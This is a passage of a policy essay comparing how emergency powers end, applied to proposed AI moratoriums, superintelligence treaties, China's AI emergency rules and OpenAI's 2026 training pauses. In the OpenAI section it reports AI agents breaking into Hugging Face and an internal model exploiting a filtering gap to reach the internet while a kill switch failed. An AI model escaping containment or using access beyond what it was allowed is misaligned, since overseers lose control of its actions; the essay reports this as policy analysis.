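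Ending the moratorium therefore requires a decision by Congress, and the restriction stays in place if Congress does nothing. Congress could lift the moratorium without adopting any of the safeguards. It could also adopt all of them but leave the moratorium in place, either because it forgot to mention the moratorium or because it could not agree to lift it. A president who favoured the moratorium could also veto a bill to lift it, as Trump vetoed the resolutions to end the border emergency in 2019.

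When presidents renew an emergency each year to keep sanctions on a foreign general, few people in Washington object. A moratorium on data centres, however, would cost some of the richest companies in the world a great deal of money, and they would lobby to end it from the first day. It might therefore be more likely to end too early than to last too long. But it would also have local allies, since by March 2026 more than 100 American communities had adopted their own moratoriums on data centres and 12 states were considering statewide ones.

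### From six months to scientific consensus

The early calls for a pause set a time limit. In March 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Neither happened. The letter did not explain why the danger would be smaller after six months, and the words "at least" allowed an extension.

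By October 2025 campaigners had replaced the end date with conditions. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote both conditions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and try to work out what such a prohibition would look like in practice.

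Both conditions describe levels of agreement, which surveys can measure. But the statement doesn't give a number for either, or name anyone to judge whether people have reached it. That is reasonable in a short statement meant to attract as many signatures as possible. A legislature would have to decide which scientists count, whether 70 or 95 percent of them make a consensus, and whether to measure public agreement by a poll, an election or a referendum. Researchers at AI companies would have a financial interest in whether the conditions are met, and so might those whose funding depends on the danger continuing.

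### Two draft treaties with opposite defaults

Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down only if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February. An international agreement is the obvious way to meet that condition.

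Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. They presented their proposal in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model:

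| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |

Some models already released exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could continue to use existing models, but any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

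The proposal also restricts research, because a limit on computation gets weaker over time. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a model trained at the limit of 10^24 operations would be as capable as one that would have taken about 240 times as many, or 2.4 × 10^26, at the start. Without the restrictions on research, the halt could fail within a few years even if every country obeyed the limit.

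The 2025 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a full draft, under which the agreement would be "of unlimited duration", like the Chemical Weapons Convention. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would hold a review conference every three years. The council could amend the agreement only by consensus, so either country could block any relaxation of the main rules.

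A country could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, which is standard wording in arms control. The rest of the withdrawal clause is much stricter than usual:

1. The country gives 12 months' notice.
2. During that time, under supervision, it hands over or permanently disables its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.
3. After leaving, it can still face "protective actions" if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware.

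In practice, a country that complied would lose its chips and gain very little by leaving, while one that did not comply could expect an attack. The draft's commentary says such barriers may not hold, and cites North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

The protective actions are the part of the draft most like an emergency power, and they have much better end conditions than the agreement itself. A state taking such action must publish the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, when inspectors verify that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or when the state itself decides that the threat is over. Congress set no such conditions in its 2001 authorisation of force against al-Qaeda. A data centre is also far easier to check than a terrorist network,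 because it either works or does not. The rules for starting an action are weaker, because a state may act on its own judgement that the evidence is credible, and the executive council reviews the attack only afterwards.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest some conditions for lifting it but leave the details open. The conditions include a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), an established consensus that the methods will work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

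Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that an agreement last five years. Finke first looked at how earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment end. None listed the achievements that would make the treaty unnecessary. Most set only a duration or a way for countries to leave.

Finke then compared possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement and found a trade-off between accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the danger, and verifiability. A fixed date is easy to verify but tracks the danger poorly. Developers could also prepare for it by stockpiling chips, then start enormous training runs as soon as the agreement expires. Progress in safety research tracks the danger well but is harder to verify. A period without AI accidents is easier to observe, but it is poor evidence, because an absence of accidents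 under strict limits does not show what would happen without them. A country that wanted to prolong the limits could even cause an accident deliberately.

The recommendation tries to avoid this problem by postponing the decision about when to relax the limits. The countries would accept limits for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they could not agree on those conditions in time, they could agree to extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a large AI data centre, so it is roughly the warning members would have if an outsider began to catch up.

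If the United States and China cannot agree, the limits stay in place under the first draft but lapse under Finke's, whose rule is the international equivalent of affirmative approval. Finke's version is easier to sign, since no government has to trust that the others will one day release it. But a country that wanted to race could refuse every proposed condition for five years and then be free of the limits. Anyone who thinks the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues do will find that unacceptable, while anyone less sure of it will be alarmed by an agreement with no end date, backed by air strikes. Neither draft is close to adoption, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

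### China's emergency framework

China has gone further than the United States in writing AI into its emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and they follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law:

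1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

This framework treats an emergency as an incident with a beginning and an end. The Emergency Response Law requires the government in charge to stop its emergency measures once it has controlled or eliminated the threat. Because control is enough, this condition is much easier to meet than one requiring the danger to be gone. If someone tampers with a model and the company takes it offline, officials can reasonably call the incident over, even though other models remain dangerous. But the officials who use the powers also decide when the threat is under control, and Chinese courts and legislatures rarely overrule them.

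The present rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures. Zhang and colleagues want them to cover catastrophes too, by requiring developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. A voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025 already works somewhat like this. It sets "red lines" for biological threats, cyber attacks and loss of control, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or release. Such a threshold makes it clear when a restriction starts, but makes it equally clear when the restriction ends only if it also specifies which safeguards would allow work to resume.

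### A pause that ended

American companies have made similar promises. In their September announcement, Sanders and Casar quoted Meta as saying it would "stop development", and OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development", if their systems advanced beyond their ability to operate them safely. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

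In August, after its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies and countries needed tools to coordinate such slowdowns.

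A second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. An internal research model had found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet and had used that gap to get limited access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had also failed. In 2024, California's legislature had passed a bill requiring a working shutdown mechanism for the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

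OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began. By then it had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. It also began a campaign to find other weaknesses a model could use to escape. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

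OpenAI could end this pause quickly because it had a narrow cause. A model had got through a particular gap, and engineers could close the gap and cut the connection behind it. If OpenAI had paused because advanced AI is dangerous in general, nothing it did in eleven days would have justified starting again.

OpenAI was also the only judge of whether it was confident enough to restart. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. So OpenAI had become confident while vulnerabilities remained. That does not prove it should have waited, since outsiders will probably always find something,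 but it is a good reason to let someone else decide. A company that pauses its own work has an incentive to end the pause early, because every day costs it money and lets its competitors catch up, whereas a government with emergency powers has an incentive to prolong them.

### Should the powers exist before the emergency?

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks threatens to make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* similarly warns that frightened democracies suspend freedoms and regret it once the fear fades.

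Frazier's version of normalisation differs from the one Gross describes, which mostly begins with an event such as a war or a bombing. If officials can declare an emergency because they expect a catastrophe, a year without one is no reason to end it, since none had happened before the declaration either. It is also hard to identify an event that would show the emergency is over, because no event started it.

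Frazier objects to using emergency powers early but does not deny that AI could cause a real emergency. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024), an earlier article on state constitutions, examined how state governments could continue to function after one and suggested that further research could show what powers legislatures would need and for how long.

People who want powers ready in advance reply that a late response to AI may not work. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, so governments need to halt development before anyone has trained such a system. Once one exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which is far more intrusive. Scher and colleagues also want measures drafted now so that leaders can adopt them quickly once they become alarmed. Zhang and colleagues compare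 such preparation to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes, which only limit the losses.

Both sides can cite history. Legislatures in a hurry write bad emergency laws, as Congress did in 1933 and 2001, and drafters with time to think are more likely to include a narrow trigger and a workable end condition. But Congress had also written in advance the emergency statutes that Truman's declaration made available, and presidents used some of them for unrelated purposes.

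Writing a power into law is different from using it. A law that lets an agency halt a training run for a specified time after a specified failure does not normalise anything if nobody uses it until that failure happens. Frazier's objection is much stronger against a power that an official can activate by declaring that the risk has grown. It is also weak against the two Sanders bills, which would have Congress pass restrictions openly and would give the president no new power to declare anything.

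### The proposals by kind of end condition

Few of these measures require anyone to find that AI has become safe before they end. The October 2025 statement comes closest, but it does not specify who would decide.

| Kind of end condition | Measure | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Cyber emergency of 2015, once used for AI rules | Lapses each April unless the president renews it |
| Date | Pause requested in the 2023 open letter | At least six months |
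| Date, then decision | Finke's proposed agreement | Five years, unless the parties agree on conditions for relaxing the limits or on two more years |
| Event | Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency is running, with rules and model reviews in place |
| Event or decision | Protective actions in the draft by Scher and colleagues | The activity stops, the chips are gone, or the acting state decides that the threat is over |
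| Measured level, with no number | Prohibition in the October 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Decision | Data centre moratorium bill | Congress passes a law that expressly lifts it |
| Decision | China's emergency response | The government in charge finds the threat controlled or eliminated |
| Decision | OpenAI's September pause | The company was confident in its new safeguards; ended on 1 October 2026 |
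| None | Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited, though the executive council can amend it by consensus |
| None | Ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent unless Congress repeals it |

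## What ended emergency powers, and rules that do not wait for the danger to pass

Ten of the fourteen powers in this table have ended, though the last column lists much that survived them. The table omits OpenAI's two pauses because the company imposed them on itself, and the climate declarations because they gave nobody any power.

| Power | Danger | End condition | Who could end it | How long it lasted | What ended it | What stayed in ordinary law |
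|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman's emergency | Soviet communism | None | President or Congress | 1950–1978 | Congress, after Vietnam and Watergate | Export controls, some sanctions and administrative powers |
| US emergency over South Africa | Apartheid government | Reforms listed in a 1986 law | President or Congress | 1985–1991 | The reforms | None of the emergency sanctions |
| US emergency over Iran | Hostile government | Yearly expiry unless the president renews | President, or Congress if it can override a veto | Since 1979 | Still in force | – |
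| US force authorisation of 2001 | Al-Qaeda and associated groups | None | Congress | Since 2001 | Still in force | Detention power, in a 2011 law |
| US force authorisations against Iraq | Saddam Hussein's government | None | Congress | 1991 and 2002 to 2025 | Repeal, 22 years after his fall | Nothing |
| Three Patriot Act powers | Terrorism and espionage | Expiry dates | Congress | 2001 (one from 2004) to 2020 | Dispute between Trump and Congress | Narrower rules on business records; old powers for old cases |
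| Section 702 | Foreign threats | Expiry dates | Congress | 2008–2026 | Dispute over the intelligence director | Collection can continue until March 2027 |
| Britain's 1974 act | Northern Ireland conflict | Renewal, mostly yearly | Parliament | 1974–2001 | A permanent replacement | Most of its powers |
| Britain's 28-day detention | Terrorism | Yearly renewal | Government or Parliament | 2006–2011 | A new government | A 14-day limit |
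| Canada's hearings and preventive arrest | Terrorism | Expiry after five years | Parliament | 2001–2007 | Opposition votes | Nothing until parliament restored both in 2013 |
| France's state of emergency | Terrorism | Renewal every few months | Government or parliament | 2015–2017 | A permanent replacement | Milder versions of several powers |
| Israel's state of emergency | War and terrorism | Yearly renewal since 1996 | Knesset | Since 1948 | Still in force | Some counter-terrorism powers, since 2016 |
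| US Covid-19 emergency | Pandemic | Yearly expiry unless the president renews | President or Congress | 2020–2023 | Congress, with Biden's signature | Wider Medicare cover for telehealth, for a time |
| US energy emergency | High prices and short supply | Yearly expiry unless the president renews | President, or Congress if it can override a veto | Since 2025 | Still in force | – |

### Why the ten powers ended

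In four cases the danger had clearly receded before the power ended, but only two of those powers ended soon afterwards. George H. W. Bush ended the South Africa emergency after the apartheid government made the reforms on Congress's list. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency after three years, and Biden signed the resolution. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023) compares the abuse of emergency powers to the abuse of morphine.

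The other two cases fit the morphine comparison better. The Iraq authorisations stayed in force for 22 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell, and Parliament made most of the 1974 act permanent after the peace in Northern Ireland. Even an opponent's death may not end emergency powers. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, pointed out that the US emergency sanctions aimed at Muammar Gadhafi were still active years after he died in 2011.

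Five powers ended while the danger that had justified them continued: Truman's emergency, the three Patriot Act powers, Section 702, Britain's 28-day detention, and Canada's hearings and arrests. France's emergency is a sixth, not counting the powers that parliament kept. Nobody had to certify that communism or terrorism was finished. These cases count against the claim that governments never give up a power while the danger lasts.

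The government could manage without most of the powers that ended this way. Section 702 is the exception, but the intelligence agencies have not yet had to do without it.

Deadlines also seem to have helped. Seven of the fourteen powers needed a legislative vote to continue, and six of those have ended, compared with four of the seven that needed no such vote. But the sample is small and hand-picked, and two of the six, Britain's 1974 act and the French emergency, ended only because parliament had put much of their content into permanent law.

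A deadline did little when the government had a safe majority, which is why Britain's temporary act lasted 26 years. It mattered when politics had changed, as in Canada in 2007, Britain in 2011 and Washington in 2020 and 2026. The deadline then gave politicians a chance to act on disagreements that had little to do with whether the danger had passed.

### Whether emergency powers ratchet upwards

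Critics of emergency powers worry that governments gain authority in each crisis and never give it back, like a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. Bradley (2013) describes the worry in those terms, but Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, doubt that any such ratchet exists.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American legal scholars, defend what they call the accommodation view, which holds that constitutional rules should relax during an emergency. Their opponents hold a strict view, that courts should enforce the rules as they always do. One argument for strictness is that any relaxation might become permanent. Posner and Vermeule reply that it is hard to find a mechanism that would keep a power in place once the fear has gone, since the same legislature that granted it could take it back. They also question whether it is harmful for people to grow used to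 a measure and stop minding it, and whether a lasting measure is necessarily bad.

*Emergencies and political change*, Posner's short reply to fellow legal scholar Mark Tushnet, goes further and stresses the good that can come of political upheaval. Emergencies have often freed governments from arrangements that had stopped working. The European Union's joint borrowing during the pandemic might be an example.

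Ten of the fourteen cases ended, which supports Posner and Vermeule's doubt that emergency powers, once granted, are never reversed. But they also ask what mechanism would keep such powers in place, and American law has one. A president can renew a national emergency with a signature, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to overrule him. A power can therefore stay in place long after most legislators have stopped wanting it, as the border emergency did in 2019. In Canada, a simple majority was enough to end the power.

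Counting endings also misses authority that continues under a different legal basis. Michael McConnell argues in City Journal that presidential power has only expanded since September 11. The history of the 2001 force authorisation gives this some support, since presidents now rely on it less partly because they claim more authority under the Constitution itself.

Posner and Vermeule are also sceptical about legal limits, and in later work they argued that elections and public opinion restrain presidents much more than statutes do. Politics played a part in nearly every ending in the table, but the law set how many people had to agree before the power ended, from one president to two thirds of Congress. Most of the designs that do not need an all-clear are attempts to change that number.

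### Ackerman's escalator

Ackerman would make the number rise with time. He calls the device a "supermajoritarian escalator", and it works in these steps:

| Stage | Who must agree | How long the emergency then lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The executive alone | One week if the legislature is in session, two weeks at most if it is not |
| First vote | A simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60 percent | Two months |
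| Third vote | 70 percent | Two months |
| Every later vote | 80 percent | Two months each time |

Suppose a bomb goes off while the legislature is sitting, and 65 percent of its members support emergency powers, then and for years afterwards. The executive acts alone for a week. The first vote passes easily and keeps the emergency in force for, say, three months. The second needs 60 percent, so it passes and adds two months. The third needs 70 percent and fails. The emergency lapses a little over five months after the bomb, whether or not the bombers are still a threat.

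With 55 percent support it would have ended two months earlier, and with 75 percent two months later. Only a majority of 80 percent or more could keep it going indefinitely.

Under a rule in a footnote, the majority needed for a new emergency falls on the same timetable on which it rose. In this example it would drop from 70 to 60 percent after two months, and the same 65 percent could then bring the powers back. Unless the drafters closed this gap, a government with steady support could hold emergency powers about half the time.

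Past votes on American surveillance suggest how demanding the escalator's top step is. In 2011 the Senate extended the three Patriot Act powers with 76 percent of the votes cast, and in 2024 it renewed Section 702 with 64 percent. The escalator would have required 80 percent by the time of each vote, so both would have failed. But neither was a vote on a state of emergency, and senators might have voted differently under a different rule.

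Ackerman expects the escalator to affect behaviour even before it ends an emergency. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators can vote for the emergency at the start, when a simple majority will pass it anyway, and say a few months later that they have supported it twice and that this is enough. This partly addresses the fear of blame that makes legislators renew powers they doubt. As evidence that there would be enough dissenters, Ackerman cites 115 members of the House who sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on 80 percent of its test votes. If every member votes, 88 can block an 80 percent majority.

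A rising threshold also gives the president more reason to hide mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents and the right to decide what to publish. In 2011, Ron Wyden knew about the bulk collection of phone records but had no such right and could not tell the public.

South Africa's post-apartheid constitution raises the majority needed to prolong an emergency only once. Parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and then extend it by up to three months, both by simple majority. Each further extension of up to three months needs a 60 percent majority. But in 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5 percent), so it could have renewed an emergency by itself for as long as it liked. Ackerman thinks only a threshold that keeps rising can prevent this.

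At the other extreme, Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60, after which the emergency must end. Ackerman rejects this because the end comes "regardless of real-world conditions", and a government still facing a real attack may break the law. The escalator lets an emergency continue, but only with very wide agreement.

### Objections to the escalator

Ackerman would let the government detain people during those first months without the evidence that the law normally requires, mainly to reassure a frightened public. In *The Priority of Morality*, the legal scholar David Cole (2004) objects that this treats the detainees as means to "a dubious public relations end". He also doubts that it would work, since locking up people the police do not suspect should not make anyone feel safer.

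In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) answered his critics by repeating his original fear that, without a limited emergency regime, a series of attacks would lead to the permanent destruction of fundamental rights. That fear is a reason to have some such regime, but it does not justify detention without suspicion. Cole's objection applies to every design here, because a rule about when a power ends does not make the power acceptable while it lasts.

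In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) distrust the idea of setting the Constitution aside in times of danger, even when the aim is to save it from distortion.

Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's escalator plan defeats itself. Only a constitutional rule would bind a later Congress, but Ackerman concedes that an amendment has no chance in the United States and suggests an ordinary statute instead. The 65 percent in the example, with the president on their side, could then lawfully vote to abolish the escalator when it was about to stop them, though embarrassment might deter them.

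Ackerman designed the escalator for attacks that come every few years, and admits that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if attacks became constant. It is a good way to keep a short emergency from becoming a long one, but it is poorly suited to measures that have to last. If the danger never lets up, emergency powers still end within about eight months unless at least 80 percent of the legislature keeps voting to renew them. A decades-long halt on AI development, of the kind Scher and colleagues want, would have to win that majority six times a year.

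### Approval within 30 days

American reformers have mostly asked for something simpler, a rule of affirmative approval for national emergencies. The newest version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), which would work like this:

1. The president declares an emergency and names the statutes to be used. The president also has to tell Congress how long the emergency should last, or state that nobody can reasonably estimate it.
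2. The emergency ends after 30 days unless Congress passes a resolution approving it. Congress can approve some of the powers and strike out others.
3. An approved emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it and Congress approves it again.
4. If Congress does not approve, the president cannot declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of that presidential term.
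5. When an emergency ends, money that officials have moved but not yet committed goes back to its original purpose.

This would reverse the advantage presidents have had since 1983, because a majority in either house could end an emergency by refusing to approve it. If members had voted as they did in 2019, the emergency over the border wall would have lapsed within weeks, and Trump could not have declared it again before leaving office in 2021.

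The rule would have less effect when the president's party controls Congress. The Senate refused to end the energy emergency in 2025, so it presumably would have voted to approve that emergency. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expects Congress to approve most declarations under a similar rule.

That estimate appears in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Reforming Emergency Powers to Uphold the Balances and Limitations* (2024), a report on the REPUBLIC Act, which is a rival bill by Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky with the same 30-day rule. An earlier version gave Congress only 72 hours. Paul's 2024 version also had a five-year limit on emergencies, but the committee removed it.

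Both bills exempt emergencies that use only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. When the committee wrote its report, the exemption covered 40 of the 43 emergencies in force. The other three concerned Cuban ships, Russian ships and the September 11 attacks. The bills would therefore have little effect on the emergencies that have lasted longest, including the one over Iran. Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat and one of the sponsors, complained in *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026) that an emergency from the Carter administration should not still be in effect, but his own bill would leave it in place.

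The exemption is partly defensible, because Congress does not much want to hold some 40 votes a year on sanctions that few members oppose. But it also exempts an important kind of abuse. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to undo Trump's emergency tariffs on Canada. The tariffs stayed, and the senators had to file the measure again in September, according to *Paul, Kaine, Klobuchar, Warner, and Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Resolution* (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2025). The Supreme Court ended those tariffs in February 2026. The REPUBLIC Act would have banned them directly, but neither bill would require Congress to approve the next unexpected use of the same law.

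In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, wants Congress to use its present opportunity to tighten these rules. He and another legal scholar, Joshua Braver, would let an ordinary emergency last only 10 to 14 days without new legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Somin would also cover sanctions emergencies, with a limit of 30 or 60 days, and let courts examine whether the threat was unusual and extraordinary.

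In 2019 Reason's *Sen. Mike Lee's Bill To Limit Trump's Emergency Powers* pointed out that a president could get around the first ARTICLE ONE Act by declaring the same emergency again every month. Lee's office replied that "such obvious shenanigans would be politically unsustainable". The newer bills address the problem better by banning repeat declarations, though a court would still have to decide when two sets of circumstances are the same.

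Presidents' restraint in using emergency powers was voluntary, and Trump's second term has shown how quickly it can weaken. Past restraint may still lead others to doubt that reform is urgent. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* calls all the safeguards of 1976 "impotent" but concedes that the system has produced "remarkably few abuses". The Senate committee reported that presidents had never invoked nearly 70 percent of the powers available to them.

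The bills have had wide support in committee but no success beyond it. A Senate committee approved the first ARTICLE ONE Act by 12 votes to 2 in July 2019, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote on Emergency Powers*. The same committee approved the REPUBLIC Act by 13 to 1 in September 2024, but the bill reached the full Senate only two weeks before that Congress ended. In 2025 Democrats on the House Budget Committee included it in a larger bill, the *Congressional Power of the Purse Act*.

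Cohen and Chip Roy, a Republican from Texas, introduced the current ARTICLE ONE Act on 20 August 2026. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10132 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first. Any later version will need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, the same obstacle its sponsors want to remove.

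For a danger that lasts, requiring affirmative approval is better than requiring a yearly notice because legislators have to vote for the power in public, but it does not make the power temporary. A president facing an open-ended danger could state that its duration cannot be estimated, and a friendly Congress could approve the emergency every year, as the Knesset has done since 1996.

### One task that can be finished

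A legislature can also authorise a specific task instead of a response to a danger. For example, it could authorise closing a country's coal plants, which can be finished even though climate change may have no end. OpenAI could end its September pause after eleven days because it had a particular gap to close. The sanctions on South Africa worked similarly because Congress had specified the steps that would lift them.

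The Iraq authorisations show what goes wrong when a law has an achievable purpose but no clause that ends it. Presidents kept citing the 2002 law for other purposes long after Saddam Hussein fell. A better draft would have ended the authority when a new Iraqi government took office or after three years, whichever came first. The time limit is needed in case the work goes badly and nobody wants to admit it.

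Governments can also present an endless job, such as preventing future terrorism, as a task that can be finished. A reasonable test is whether an opponent of the government could tell from public evidence that the work was done. Destroying a named stock of weapons or repairing a known flaw in a power grid would pass this test, but making the country secure would not.

This design suits a lasting danger only if the danger can be split into separate tasks. Even then, a government may finish one task and ask for another, and a long series of tasks can amount to a permanent power. But each request at least makes the legislature decide again, knowing the results of the last task.

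### Narrow powers that stay on the books

Some powers can stay in the law permanently without much harm if each use is small and short. The British police, for example, have a permanent power to hold terrorism suspects for up to 14 days before charging them. A judge has to approve most of that time, and each detention ends without anyone having to decide whether terrorism is over.

The orders that have kept old American power plants open show how such a power can spread. The Energy Department went from issuing orders for a few days in extreme weather to issuing them one after another, each lasting up to 90 days. The law limited how long each order could last but not how many the department could issue.

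Careful wording is not enough by itself because, as Ackerman writes, "lawyers are cheap", and a president can always find good ones to stretch a definition. A narrow power also needs somebody outside the executive who can refuse. For the power plants, Congress could limit the total to 90 days in any year and require a court to approve anything longer.

With that protection, a narrow power is probably the best design for sudden events within a lasting danger, but it works badly for measures that have to apply all the time. For example, a regulator could stop a single AI training run for 30 days after a safety failure. But if the law allowed a ban on all large training runs for only 30 days at a time, keeping the ban in place would require a new exception every 30 days.

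### Moving the measure into ordinary law

If a government is to have measures that must apply all the time, they belong in ordinary law. Greene recommends this for dangers that do not pass, and Britain's Climate Change Act was ordinary law from the start. The legislature then has to defend the measure as permanent. It can no longer claim that the danger will soon be over, which may have been the main reason people accepted the measure.

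Ordinary law has restraints that do not depend on an expiry date, and control over money is one of the oldest. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so every Congress must agree to pay for it, even though the need for an army never passes. Nobody has to declare that need over for the limit to apply. In republican Rome, a dictator had vast military powers but still depended on the Senate for money.

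Budgets are a much weaker check on measures that cost the government little, such as sanctions lists and bans. The cost of a ban on training large AI models would fall mainly on the developers, so a Congress that disliked the ban could do little by refusing funds.

Courts can help more with measures that a government can easily keep in place for years. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, argue that judges are worse placed to correct the failures of democracy during an emergency than in normal times. They may well be right about the first weeks. A judge who rules a few days after an attack knows far less than the government, and a mistake could lead to deaths. These reasons for deference weaken as the years pass. By 2019 the United States had held Moath al-Alwi for 17 years, and a court asked to review his detention had a long record to examine and no need to hurry.

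Some lawyers think that writing a drastic measure into law does more damage than the measure itself. Vladeck illustrates this argument with a driver who runs a red light on the way to the emergency room. The driver had a good reason, but a judge should not therefore rule the act lawful. The Supreme Court made a mistake of this kind in 1944, when it upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The camps closed soon after the war, but the ruling remained a precedent for decades.

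This is a good reason not to legalise a desperate act after the fact, and it is close to Gross's worry about normalisation. The reason is less persuasive for a measure that a legislature has debated in advance and expects to use for decades. Such a measure will shape the rest of the law in any case. If it formally remains an emergency measure, courts are likely to examine it less closely and the public may keep expecting it to end.

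A more practical objection is that permanent law has no deadline, so its critics lose their best chance to bargain. The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced a power that ministers had to defend every year with a permanent one. Legislatures can keep some of this leverage by putting an expiry date on ordinary law as well. *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive*, from the University of Virginia's Miller Center, recommends that laws passed in response to a crisis expire after four to five years. It suggests that an expiry date on the 2001 force authorisation might have prompted an overdue debate about whether to continue the war on terror.

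Members are less likely to treat a vote at that interval as a formality than a yearly one, and there may have been an election since the last vote. Since the danger will still be there, the vote should decide whether the measure still works and is worth the burden it imposes.

Two arrangements mostly serve to hide that an emergency power is permanent. In one, the president renews a national emergency each year by signature, so a law with an expiry date lasts for decades. The other is a chain of short orders, as with the power plants. Renewal by simple majority is not much better where the government always has the votes. In each case the power is officially justified as temporary, though hardly anyone involved expects it to end soon.

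A legislature can handle most lasting dangers by dividing the measures. It can put those it expects to need for decades into ordinary law, with full review by the courts and a vote every few years, and grant short emergency powers for sudden events that lapse without approval. The difficult measures are those that seem too drastic for ordinary law but may have to last for decades, such as imprisonment without trial or a worldwide halt to AI development. An escalator, which requires a larger majority for each renewal, would end them within months unless support stayed overwhelming. Ordinary law could keep them in force, but their supporters would have to persuade people to accept them without promising that the measures will end.

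## Whether the danger from AI can be said to end

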